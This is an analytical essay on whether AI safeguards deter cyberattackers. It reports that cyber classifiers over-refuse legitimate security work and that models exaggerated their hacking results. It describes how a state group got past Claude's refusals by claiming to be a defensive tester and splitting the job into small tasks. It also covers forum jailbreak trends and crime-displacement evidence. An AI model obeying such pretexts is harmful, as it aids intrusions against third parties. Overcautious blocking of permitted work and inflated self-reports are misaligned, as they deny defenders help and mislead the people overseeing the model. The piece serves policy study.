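Security professionals most often complain that safeguards restrict defenders but not attackers. A defender obeys the terms of service and gives up when a model refuses, while an attacker lies, opens another account or downloads GLM-5.3. The example people cite is the break-in at Hugging Face, when leading American models would not help the company but GLM-5.2 did.

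Anthropic deliberately blocks a good deal of legitimate security work on Fable 5. Its classifiers block bug bounty research, writing working exploits, and penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems. Anthropic acknowledges that professionals do all of this every day, but says it expects to keep blocking it until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Fable 5 should still help with fixing known flaws, reading logs, responding to break-ins and reverse-engineering malware.

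The classifiers block even some of those permitted requests, because Anthropic set them to stop many probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. The company made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

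Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. That average shows little about how often they interrupted security staff. If security staff accounted for 2% of all sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall rate could still be below 5%. Anthropic's launch announcement does not give a separate figure for security work, which would be far more useful.

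*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measures refusals of legitimate security work, though in models older than Fable 5. The study used 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams protect networks against intruders. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as requests that meant the same thing in neutral language. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They were more likely to refuse when users said they had permission.

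That last result makes some sense, because an attacker can easily claim to have permission, and a model that sees only the conversation has little reason to believe the claim. But the student defending a network can't offer better evidence in a chat window, so someone outside the conversation has to check who the student is.

OpenAI has made a similar trade. It says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It admits that they also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. On a deliberately difficult set of hacking examples, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of what it should have. Loosening it to spare defenders would presumably make it miss more, unless OpenAI also made it better at telling defenders from attackers.

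Developers can sometimes reduce wrongful refusals with little loss of safety. In OpenAI's tests of refusal training without the monitoring system, GPT-5.5 refused about 8% of harmless requests in advanced biology and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. The share of severe biology requests that the model handled safely fell only from 95.8% to 94.3%. Fable 5 at first passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic later narrowed its biology classifier so that it stops far fewer harmless questions.

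### Fuller access for vetted defenders

Both companies answer the complaint mainly by identifying defenders and giving them more access. Mythos 5 went first to the organisations in Project Glasswing, a small group of security teams and companies that run important software and infrastructure. Anthropic planned a wider programme from the start, and in October it announced the three tiers for qualifying security professionals. It has also planned a separate programme to give a small number of biology researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place.

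Individuals can verify their identity and apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and employers can apply for a whole team. Members get more help confirming flaws, analysing malicious software, building detection systems and testing patches, provided they work in systems they have permission to test. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models, which is sensible because a stolen login would give a criminal the same privileges.

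Vetted defenders can therefore have a better model than attackers can download. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scores well above GLM-5.3. For these defenders, at least, the opposite of the complaint is true. The safeguards on Fable 5 allow Anthropic to sell the same underlying model to the public without giving criminals that advantage.

The people left out are mostly those whom a company cannot easily check or does not wish to serve. At launch, Mythos 5 had no access route for researchers who look for flaws independently, although they find many of the flaws that companies fix. Access can also depend on nationality. When the US government first allowed Mythos 5 back in late June, only a set of American organisations could use it, and foreign partners had to wait. OpenAI restricts access for organisations and countries it considers high-risk, which can exclude an honest hospital administrator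 as well as the local intelligence service.

A small hospital may qualify for access to the model and still gain nothing, because nobody there has time to apply or to act on what the model finds. The hospital depends on its software suppliers to have access and send it patches.

Defenders outside these programmes can also download GLM-5.3, and many will find it good enough. Some cannot use it, because their employer bans Chinese models, or because they cannot afford the chips to run it and are not allowed to send confidential code to a hosting company. Criminals are not bound by such rules, so the complaint is fair for these defenders. A quicker, cheaper identity check would help them more than weaker safeguards for everyone.

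## What cybercriminals have been observed doing with AI

Tests show what an attacker could do with a model, but not how many attackers try or which models they use. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) investigates these questions by studying forums where many cybercriminals discuss their work. It uses CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back more than 15 years. People on these forums discuss stolen accounts, cheating at video games, romance scams and various small schemes for making money online.

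The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025. Two of the researchers read and classified 3,203 of these. The team drew 300 threads at random and another 300 from across the topics that a sorting program had identified. They used a small open-weight model to select the other 2,603, which it classified as about programming with AI. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's selection would have been misleading on its own, because it favoured long threads about programming and missed more common uses. One researcher therefore also read more than 20,000 discussions from the three samples. The team later extended the data to July 10, 2026, and read 575 more threads.

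### Jailbreaks became scarce

Forum users had some early success jailbreaking mainstream chatbots, but from late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Many reported that DeepSeek's models were less strict than American ones. Others turned to open-weight models they could run offline. A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working because nobody else can update the user's copy. However, users found these models slow and much less capable, and said they needed powerful hardware.

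The safeguards had pushed these users to a worse tool. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to hinder novices from using AI for crime on a large scale. They admit this may seem odd in a paper otherwise critical of the AI industry. The complaints continued into 2026, by which time people were sharing more elaborate jailbreaks.

The forums may make jailbreaking look harder than it is. Someone with a good jailbreak has a reason not to post it, since the developer's staff can read a public forum too. In July 2026, FAR.AI could still break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for a few hundred dollars, using software and experience that most forum users probably lack. The shortage of jailbreaks on the forums probably reflects the posters' limited skill as well as the strength of the safeguards.

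### Novices gained little from unguarded tools

Sellers on the forums also offered "Dark AI", chatbots that supposedly would answer anything and had been trained on hacking material. The best known was WormGPT. Many people asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence of novices succeeding with these tools, either to learn or to build working programs. Users said the tools could not write usable code without a lot of expert guidance. The apparent developers of one such product, which they later withdrew, admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". It ran on GPT-J 6B, an old open-weight model with six billion weights, and they said anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

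This weakens the case for safeguards. If novices gain little from an unguarded model, they lose little when a model refuses, and their lack of skill may protect the public more than the safeguards do.

However, the Dark AI tools were weak as well as unguarded. GLM-5.2 has more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-J and is far more capable. A fairer test would give novices a strong model that refused none of their requests. The closest case in the forum data is their use of Claude for ordinary programming, which became common in January 2026 and which Claude's safeguards mostly allow. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it without expertise, and other users finished a program but could not make money from it. This suggests that a lack of skill, including business skill, was a large part of the problem.

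Novices could also already use scripts written by others, as most cybercriminals do. They can buy these scripts, or get them free once they have become less effective. A novice with a ready-made script gains little from a chatbot that writes an unreliable one. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software flaw. People who could already program did save time, but mostly on generic tasks that need no jailbreak.

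Outsiders had also expected unguarded chatbots to teach people how to hack. The researchers think this underestimates the social appeal of hacking, since many newcomers want the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

### Spam, scams and sexual images

AI made more difference to criminals who needed text or pictures in bulk. Forum users filled websites with generated articles to earn money from advertising, and sold generated e-books for perhaps a few hundred dollars a week. One person who ran romance scams claimed to answer victims in a cloned voice and, when pressed, to appear on video calls with a fake face. Even these businesses took a lot of manual work. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims because lonely people could now talk to chatbots instead.

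Refusals do little to prevent most of this, because a request for a blog post or a friendly message looks harmless. Account bans and usage limits seem to cause criminals more trouble. The forums have an active market in resold chatbot accounts, and users ask for help evading bans. By 2026 some sellers were taking other criminals' money for access to Claude that they never provided.

Sexual images are different because a service can often recognise requests for them. In spring 2023, one forum user charged $1 to turn a photograph of a woman into a fake nude. Hughes and colleagues reason that customers would not have paid if a popular tool could easily have made such pictures. They suggest tracking the price of fake nudes to measure how well safeguards work.

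In early 2026, the image generator in Grok was part of the social network X and had few restrictions on sexual content. People easily used it to make sexual and violent images of real people without their consent, and the scandal led to calls to ban X. X also gave the tool a huge audience and its owner promoted the lack of restrictions, so we can't isolate the effect of weak safeguards from this case. Still, it is good evidence that a safeguard on a popular product can matter a great deal when its users need no skill to do harm.

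### What the companies see

AI companies know more than forum researchers about individual attackers, because they can read the attackers' conversations with their models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a ransomware seller, apparently based in Britain, who seemed unable to write the difficult parts without Claude and charged $400 to $1,200 for the result. The Cambridge researchers had looked for this kind of gain among low-skilled criminals and not found it. The case shows that studying forums can miss people who benefit, though it does not overturn a survey of thousands of threads. OpenAI's findings, published in October 2025, were closer to those of the Cambridge researchers. Attackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already used, OpenAI said, which made them faster without giving them new abilities.

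Hughes and colleagues advise caution about case studies from security companies, which have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. AI companies have mixed incentives, because catching a dangerous user makes their monitoring look good but also shows that their model helped.

In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were running a defensive test, and they divided the job into small tasks that looked harmless. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made only a few important decisions in each attack. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September,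 and over about ten days it banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. By then the group had broken into a small number of the 30.

Hughes and colleagues point out that Claude mainly coordinated common open-source hacking tools, which let the group operate at greater scale but gave it no new capabilities. They also cite a rebuttal that stressed how often the attempts failed. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

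The group got past the model's refusals with a simple lie, and monitoring caught it too late for some of the victims. Its choice of model is more surprising, because Saxe thinks serious attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models while the developers are watching. This group did, and lost its accounts. It may have accepted that risk because open-weight models were then much worse at hacking. AISI estimated that they were six to ten months behind in that period. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, the same group would have less reason to accept being watched, and if it moved to a private copy, Anthropic would learn nothing about its next campaign.

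These reports cannot show which models attackers prefer overall, because each company mainly sees misuse of its own models. A few cases give a wider view. In early 2025 Microsoft described a group that used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services, altered the services to bypass their safeguards, and resold access. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. They were willing to pay for a closed model even though free open-weight models existed. Identity checks might not have stopped this, because the accounts belonged to honest customers.

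In a contrasting case that Google reported in November 2025, hackers working for the Russian government attacked Ukraine with malware that queried a language model for commands while it ran. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face's hosting service. Investigators could identify the model because the malware had to contact it. If the hackers had generated the same commands beforehand with a private model and pasted them in, the code would probably not have shown which model they used.

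### Talk of GLM-5.2, but few traces of private use

The Cambridge data ends 24 days after GLM-5.2's public release, too soon to show much of the model's effect. The researchers also tracked how often forum users mentioned particular products, but their list was mostly closed models and included neither GLM nor DeepSeek.

Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Others told it that they wanted to protect their company from an attack. That fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 usually refused requests that stated a malicious purpose but helped with those that didn't.

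People who need a jailbreak for GLM-5.2 are probably not running altered copies of it, since an altered copy would not refuse their requests. They may be using a hosting company's service, where someone could still monitor their use. Baker also said that much of the AI-written malware then circulating was not very good, because attackers' skill lagged behind their ambitions.

Attackers have used AI agents in 2026, though it is unclear from public accounts which models they used. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a newsletter summary that AI agents wrote and no person checked before publication, gives two examples. Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for attacks on the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations. The group used ARTEX, an open program for running AI agents that break into networks, and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. CrowdStrike,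 a security company, identified four operators using AI agents, one of whom reached at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. Open programs like ARTEX can direct closed models as well as open-weight ones, so neither example confirms that the attackers ran a private copy of a model.

Confirmed cases of attackers using private models would be rare even if such attacks were common, because only the attacker has a log of what the model wrote. Defenders can still see the attack on their own network, but they usually cannot tell what helped the attacker prepare it. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin overstated this slightly when he told Axios that an attacker running GLM-5.2 privately would be completely invisible to AI companies and defenders.

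### The first weeks after GLM-5.3

Anthropic warned on September 29 that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased what malicious actors could do. A week later Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and generally supports open-weight models, replied that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He quotes and reconsiders the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

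He originally reasoned that people had described Mythos Preview in April as a weapon that would cause a disaster if criminals obtained it. GLM-5.3 had now crossed the same threshold of ability, and its weights had been public for over a month. He concluded that if someone had accidentally released Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but he thought they would accelerate an existing trend rather than jump suddenly.

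Lambert was right to treat the warnings as a testable prediction, but 39 days is a short test. Criminals need time to hear about a model, get it running and learn to use it, and victims of a quiet break-in may not discover it for months. The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is also weak evidence, because investigators could rarely identify the model an attacker used. The lack of a visible disaster is better evidence, since people would notice widespread failures of banks or hospitals even if nobody could identify the model.

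### Where the October vulnerabilities came from

Two weeks after Lambert's first essay, so many serious software flaws and break-ins became public that people began talking of "Black October". In *AISN #84*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attributed this both to AI finding flaws and to AI helping hackers exploit them. There is much better evidence for the first cause.

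The most alarming flaws were in PHP, a programming language used on the servers of roughly 70% of websites. Two errors in how it handled memory could let a stranger take control of a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody then knew how to turn it into an attack. The security team could not agree on a fix that would not break other software, and work stopped and restarted for months.

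The security company Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme for fixing open-source software when one of its researchers reported a working attack on August 11, 2026. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying error that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported it on August 24. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both closed models.

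GLM-5.3 cannot have caused the discovery of the PHP flaws, because its weights came out 17 days after the first report. Defenders found the flaws with closed models and spent over two months preparing a fix. Fasano and colleagues report that other defenders, organisations in Project Glasswing, had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws. Le Fil IA reports that newly published flaws in all software rose from about 4,000 a month in April to 15,000.

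The PHP team planned to publish its fix on October 22, but two days earlier a post on a discussion site revealed that the flaws existed, though not how they worked (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). PHP brought its release forward by a day. Chainguard, which supplies secure versions of open-source software, published corrected versions more than six hours before PHP did, which gave attackers a chance to study the corrections. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Chainguard's Dan Lorenc as saying that his team had found the flaw on its own the night it first heard that something was wrong with PHP. If one company could do that with so little information, a determined criminal might have done the same.

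### Disclosures and attacks

A disclosure means somebody has found a security flaw and told others. The flaw may have existed for years, and disclosing it may make the public safer because people can then fix it. Most of the October alarm began with disclosures, but some attacks accompanied them.

The Hacker News wrote on October 21 that nobody had reported an attack using the PHP flaws. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) later reported that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix came out and three days before the public leak. Whoever made the attempt had therefore either found the flaw independently or heard about it privately. The attempt does not contradict OpenAI's statement, reported in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), that AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

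Two serious flaws in GitLab, a program that teams use to store and manage code, became public in quick succession. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began using one in September, a day after it became public. *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers the other, which had been present in 12 years of releases. An attacker soon tried it on the server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system, according to *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026). Alpine's staff had updated GitLab but found that the update had not fixed the underlying flaw.

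Later lists of the autumn's incidents use looser criteria. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) list a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance alongside a Microsoft outage and a halt to US flights caused by a router upgrade. The table separates the main security events by what defenders disclosed and what attackers did.

| Target | What defenders disclosed | What attackers did |
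|---|---|---|
| PHP | Two flaws that researchers had reported in August | Made at least one attempt before the fix |
| GitLab, September | A flaw that let strangers read files on the server | Began using it a day later |
| GitLab, October | A flaw in 12 years of releases | Tried to break into Alpine Linux's server |
| LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models | No flaw in advance | Published a version that stole passwords |
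| Binance | No flaw in advance | Apparently stole billions of dollars |

According to Le Fil IA, Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, counted only four of about 16 major incidents as having happened in the week of the PHP release. The rest were earlier discoveries disclosed that week. He was still alarmed, and Mowshowitz quotes him comparing the moment to March 1, 2020, just before the pandemic closed much of the world.

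The September GitLab attack was as fast as one would expect if attackers were using AI to study fixes, as Epoch AI's researchers did with Firefox. But speed alone doesn't show that they used AI, because even before criminals had language models, they sometimes attacked within a day of a disclosure.

Defenders caused much of the disruption on the day of the PHP release. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Attacks may come later. According to The Hacker News, a security company counted about 884,000 internet-facing servers whose reported PHP version is too old to receive an official fix. Nobody has confirmed that all of them have the flaws, but any that do will stay vulnerable until their owners upgrade them or protect them another way.

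### Lambert's second judgement

Lambert wrote on October 30 that he largely stood by his earlier view but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He regretted the word "fine". He now expected an expensive and difficult period in which the software industry would have to change how it worked. He also gave some of the people he had criticised more credit for predicting an unstable period rather than a catastrophe. He still thought that a flaw was only one part of an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, the attacker also has to get people to visit a harmful web page.

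The October events do not refute his claim about GLM-5.3, since the largest disclosures came from defenders using closed models, but they make it harder to test. Attackers now have many more published flaws to work from and a downloadable model that can help turn those flaws into attacks. If break-ins rise this winter, the cause could be the disclosures, GLM-5.3 or both.

A moderate rise would also be easy to miss, because it might look like an ordinary bad year and leave nothing unusual in the forums or the companies' logs. Seized computers would be better evidence, because police who arrest a gang can check whether its machines hold an open-weight model and can sometimes see what the gang asked it to do.

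## Evidence from other fields that small obstacles deter

A seized computer can show which model a gang used, but not how many people gave up because a model refused them. Researchers in older fields have had decades to count such people. Their most useful cases are those where one means of doing harm became harder to use while others stayed available, since guarded models also exist alongside unguarded ones.

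### Household gas in Britain

In the early 1960s, British homes burned gas made from coal, which contained carbon monoxide and accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Over the following years, suppliers switched to gas without carbon monoxide, mainly for economic reasons, so the change was close to a natural experiment. Other methods of suicide remained available, and some became easier to use as more people owned cars and had access to psychotropic medicines.

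*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Suicides by gas, which had numbered nearly 2,300 a year, almost disappeared. The total fell by about 2,000, so other methods can have replaced only a little over a tenth of the gas suicides.

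Other ways of counting show more displacement to other methods. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell, but suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, attributed part of this rise to drug overdoses among women and younger men. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, found that suicides by other methods were 28% higher ten years after the change began than just before it. They still report that total suicides fell by a third between 1962–63 and 1970–71.

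Some countries saw no such fall. In the Netherlands gas suicides also nearly ended, yet the overall rate rose by 31% between 1962 and 1973. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew argue that other methods were becoming more common there anyway. That explanation suits their theory, but Lim and colleagues offer a way to check it, using 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines. If people were switching methods, the restrictions that prevented the most deaths by the restricted method should have coincided with the largest rises in deaths by other methods. They found no significant link. The slope was −0.06, with a plausible range from −0.25 to 0.14, whereas complete switching would have given −1. They did not adjust for trends already under way, so their result is good evidence against complete switching and weaker evidence against a moderate amount.

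The reverse happened when gas first became a common method. *Suicide epidemics* reports that the male suicide rate in England and Wales rose from 22.1 per 100,000 in 1919 to 28.6 in 1935. Gas suicides rose by 7.4 per 100,000 while suicides by all other methods fell by only 0.9, so most of the gas deaths seem to have been additional ones. The Depression may have contributed, but it would probably have raised suicides by other methods too. This case is evidence against the view that a new open-weight model merely replaces tools that attackers already had.

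### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

Between 2008 and 2011 Sri Lanka phased out three highly toxic pesticides that had been used in many suicides, though farmers could still buy others. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to project the 2001–2010 trend forward and compare it with what happened. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected, 394 more by other methods, and 495 fewer overall. These estimates come from separate models, so they don't add up exactly. By these figures, the rise in other methods offset about two-fifths of the fall in pesticide suicides. The margins of error are wide, and the paper's text at one point gives the rise in other methods as 645, which doesn't match its table.

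Hospital records help explain the net gain. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) followed 79,780 patients at ten hospitals from 2002 to 2019. After the bans, the share of poisonings that involved pesticides fell by 18%, but the death rate among pesticide patients fell by 67%. Many people still harmed themselves, but with something less deadly, and survived.

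Sri Lanka later restricted four much less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to suicide. Poisonings did not fall, and the death rate among pesticide patients roughly doubled, presumably because some people turned to more dangerous products. A restriction can therefore do harm if people switch to a worse substitute.

The Sri Lankan authorities also had to keep banning pesticides, one after another, as each became common in self-harm, according to *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*. Bandara, Wickrama and colleagues (2024), in *Reflections on the trends of suicide in Sri Lanka, 1997–2022*, found that the overall suicide rate fell from 38 per 100,000 to 15 over those 25 years. But the rate among men has been rising again since about 2016, mostly through hanging. The researchers think a slow shift between methods may be part of the reason, along with the country's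 economic troubles.

### Locks, lighting and police patrols

Criminologists have studied displacement longest, because it is the standard objection to situational crime prevention, which means changing a place or product to make a particular crime harder. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, which contained 574 separate checks for side effects. In 26% of the checks crime seemed to have moved, and in 27% the benefit seemed to have spread to places or targets the project had not covered. Offenders may avoid a whole neighbourhood, for instance, because they don't know which streets have the new cameras.

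The 26% is the share of checks in which reviewers found any evidence "consistent with" displacement, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains, though people sometimes take it to mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes moved elsewhere. Only 13 evaluations had enough data to compare how much crime moved to other places with how much was prevented, and on average the amount that moved was smaller.

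The breakdown in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* is less encouraging for applying these results to AI. Nearly half the checks looked for crime that had moved to another place. Only 49 looked for offenders who had changed their methods, the closest match to switching models. Of those, 22% found displacement and 12% found that benefits had spread. The Center also warns that offenders may switch to crimes that researchers rarely detect, such as internet fraud.

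A large experiment in Bogotá challenges the optimistic view even for street crime. The city increased police patrols and services such as street cleaning on streets chosen at random from a group of 1,919. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, found that crime mostly seemed to move to neighbouring streets, and that property crime moved most easily. The working-paper version rules out a fall of more than 2% to 3% in total crime, but it also found suggestive evidence that murders and rapes fell by 5% across the city. The researchers suggest that a police presence may permanently deter crimes of passion, whereas a thief with a lasting motive moves to another street.

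The studies disagree on how common displacement is, but they agree fairly well on which offenders move. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects casual offenders to stop, and those who steal for money or to pay for drugs to look for another target. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant one. Even motivated offenders tend to stay with places and methods they know, and they commit fewer crimes while they learn new ones. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no rise in the several other crimes they checked.

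### Google's login challenges

Account security offers the cleanest comparison between kinds of attacker. When someone enters the right password from an unfamiliar place, Google may ask for further proof of identity. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) identified hijacking attempts from early 2018 and checked how many of these challenges the attackers passed. Their data covered 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers who had tricked many people out of their passwords, and 453 to attackers who targeted particular people.

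| What Google asked for | Bots blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place of the last login | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |
| The owner's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| A code texted to the owner's phone | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| A tap on a prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The bot figures in the top two rows and the 50% figure come from small samples. Some bots may also have been used only to check whether a password worked, without attempting the challenge.

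Questions about the account owner stopped bots but hardly slowed phishers, because a phisher can put the same question on a fake login page. Once one person thinks of doing this, others can buy it in a kit. *The Anatomy of Account-Takeover* (Milka, 2018), by a Google engineer, describes a market for ready-made phishing kits, password-stealing software and leaked passwords. It also reports evidence that attackers had begun collecting the answers to login challenges. An obstacle that only requires information loses most of its value once someone builds a way around it into a kit. A code or prompt on the owner's phone holds up much better, because a kit cannot include the victim's phone.

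Targeted attackers got past the texted code about a quarter of the time, and they could try again. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed about three times out of four. Real attempts are not independent, and some attackers gave up after as many as 12 challenges. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) describes criminals who charge about $750 to break into one account and may keep trying for more than a month. Thomas and Moscicki estimate that only one user in a million faces this level of risk. No user who relied solely on security keys, small devices that will not work on a fake site, fell for targeted phishing during the investigation.

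Doerfler and colleagues did not follow the blocked attackers to other accounts or other companies, so the table shows how often the obstacle blocked attackers, not how much crime it prevented. About half of honest users also failed to sign in at first, though 97% got into their accounts within a short period.

### Chemicals for making explosives

The evidence on explosives is much weaker and consists mostly of individual cases. Governments restrict the sale of precursors, chemicals that people can turn into bombs. European Union rules in force since 2021 bar the public from buying several of them above set concentrations without a licence, and require sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

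Organised groups have repeatedly switched bomb materials when governments restricted the ones they were using. After Britain restricted the strongest ammonium nitrate fertiliser in Northern Ireland in 1972, the IRA learned to use a weaker kind that farmers could still buy, and went on making very large bombs for more than twenty years. After Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, insurgents smuggled fertiliser in from Pakistan and also turned to a different industrial chemical. The restrictions probably made both groups spend more time and effort, but nobody can say how many attacks that prevented.

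Controls have worked better when a purchase drew attention. In 2011 a chemical supplier and a freight company in the United States each reported an order by Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas who was planning a bombing. The FBI arrested him before he could build the bomb. In 2004 staff at a London storage depot told police about a large quantity of fertiliser, and police watched the group that owned it, then arrested its members.

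A report helps only if somebody acts on it. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011 and then shot 69 others dead, had set up a farming business that gave him a plausible reason to buy fertiliser. Norwegian customs had passed his name to the security service over a small order of chemicals from abroad, but the service did not follow up in time.

### When an obstacle works

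Small obstacles work best against people who are acting on impulse or taking an easy opportunity. Many suicidal crises pass, and a person who cannot use the method at hand may never try another. The same reasoning applies to murders in Bogotá and casual shoplifting, but not to the IRA, which had years to find a way around each restriction.

Small obstacles also work when the substitute is harder to use or less effective. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans saved lives more in this way than by changing people's minds, since many people still attempted suicide but survived because they used something less lethal. Later restrictions on milder pesticides failed because the substitutes were no less lethal. Login prompts sent to an account owner's phone stop bots for a similar reason. Bot operators don't act on impulse, but to get past a prompt they need the owner's phone or cooperation, which they can't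 get for a million accounts.

Finally, an obstacle can help by exposing the people who try to get past it. That was the main value of the controls on explosives in the Aldawsari case. Aldawsari was determined, and if he had not been exposed, he would have had time to find another supplier.

An obstacle can work without all three advantages. The change to British gas prevented thousands of deaths even though nobody was watching the users. But when an obstacle has none of the three, the evidence from these fields gives little reason to expect a lasting effect.

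### How far this applies to AI

AI differs most from the gas case in how easily people can copy the substitute. British suppliers changed the gas for whole districts at once, and no household could go back. Catalytic converters, which remove carbon monoxide from car exhaust, are a closer comparison because governments required them only in new cars. Lim and colleagues report that exhaust suicides in England and Wales still fell by 58% between 1992 and 1998, as older cars left the roads. In Australia, exhaust suicides rose over the decade after converters became compulsory.

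Safeguards on new closed models resemble catalytic converters on new cars in that older versions without them remain in use. Unlike old cars, old model weights don't wear out. They become less useful only by comparison with newer models, and each strong open-weight release gives attackers a new substitute that can be better than the last.

Obstacles also differ in how easily one person can package a way past them for others. A burglar who works out how to open a new lock still has to visit every house, but one person who strips the refusals from GLM-5.3 can share the result with thousands. Phishing kits show how quickly such sharing can leave only a few specialists facing an obstacle that everyone used to face. Safeguards that can be beaten with information alone are the most exposed, since a working jailbreak is text that anyone can paste. Identity checks are more like the owner's phone,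 because a criminal can steal or rent a verified account but cannot make a thousand free copies of it.

To help attackers, packaged tools also have to work well, and buyers have to trust them. The forum users who complained about safeguards had been able to buy "Dark AI" for years, but it helped them little. Defenders will lose some of this protection if sellers begin to offer well-made tools built on the best open-weight models.

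A determined attacker also needs to succeed only once. Someone probing a chatbot can rephrase a request hundreds of times, much as the hired hackers kept returning to one account. Each attempt on a closed service puts the attacker's own account at risk, but nobody else sees attempts on a private copy. Google's figures follow roughly the same pattern as the calculation in which 50 extra hours stopped 63% of novices' attacks and 5% of patient attackers'. We can't use them to fill in the missing numbers for AI, though, because a blocked chatbot user can switch to a different chatbot, while a blocked hijacker still needs that victim's phone.

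Misuse most resembles the favourable cases when people act on impulse with whatever product is already open. For example, someone who makes fake nude images of a classmate often has no technical skill and no plan, and many such users would not go looking for an open-weight image generator if the popular app refused. The trouble with Grok's image tool in early 2026 fits this pattern. A person in a suicidal crisis who asks a chatbot about methods is an even closer match, since the gas and pesticide studies measured suicide. The comparison is still imperfect, because removing carbon monoxide took away the means, while a refusal withholds only information that the person may find elsewhere. But a chatbot can also urge the person to seek help.

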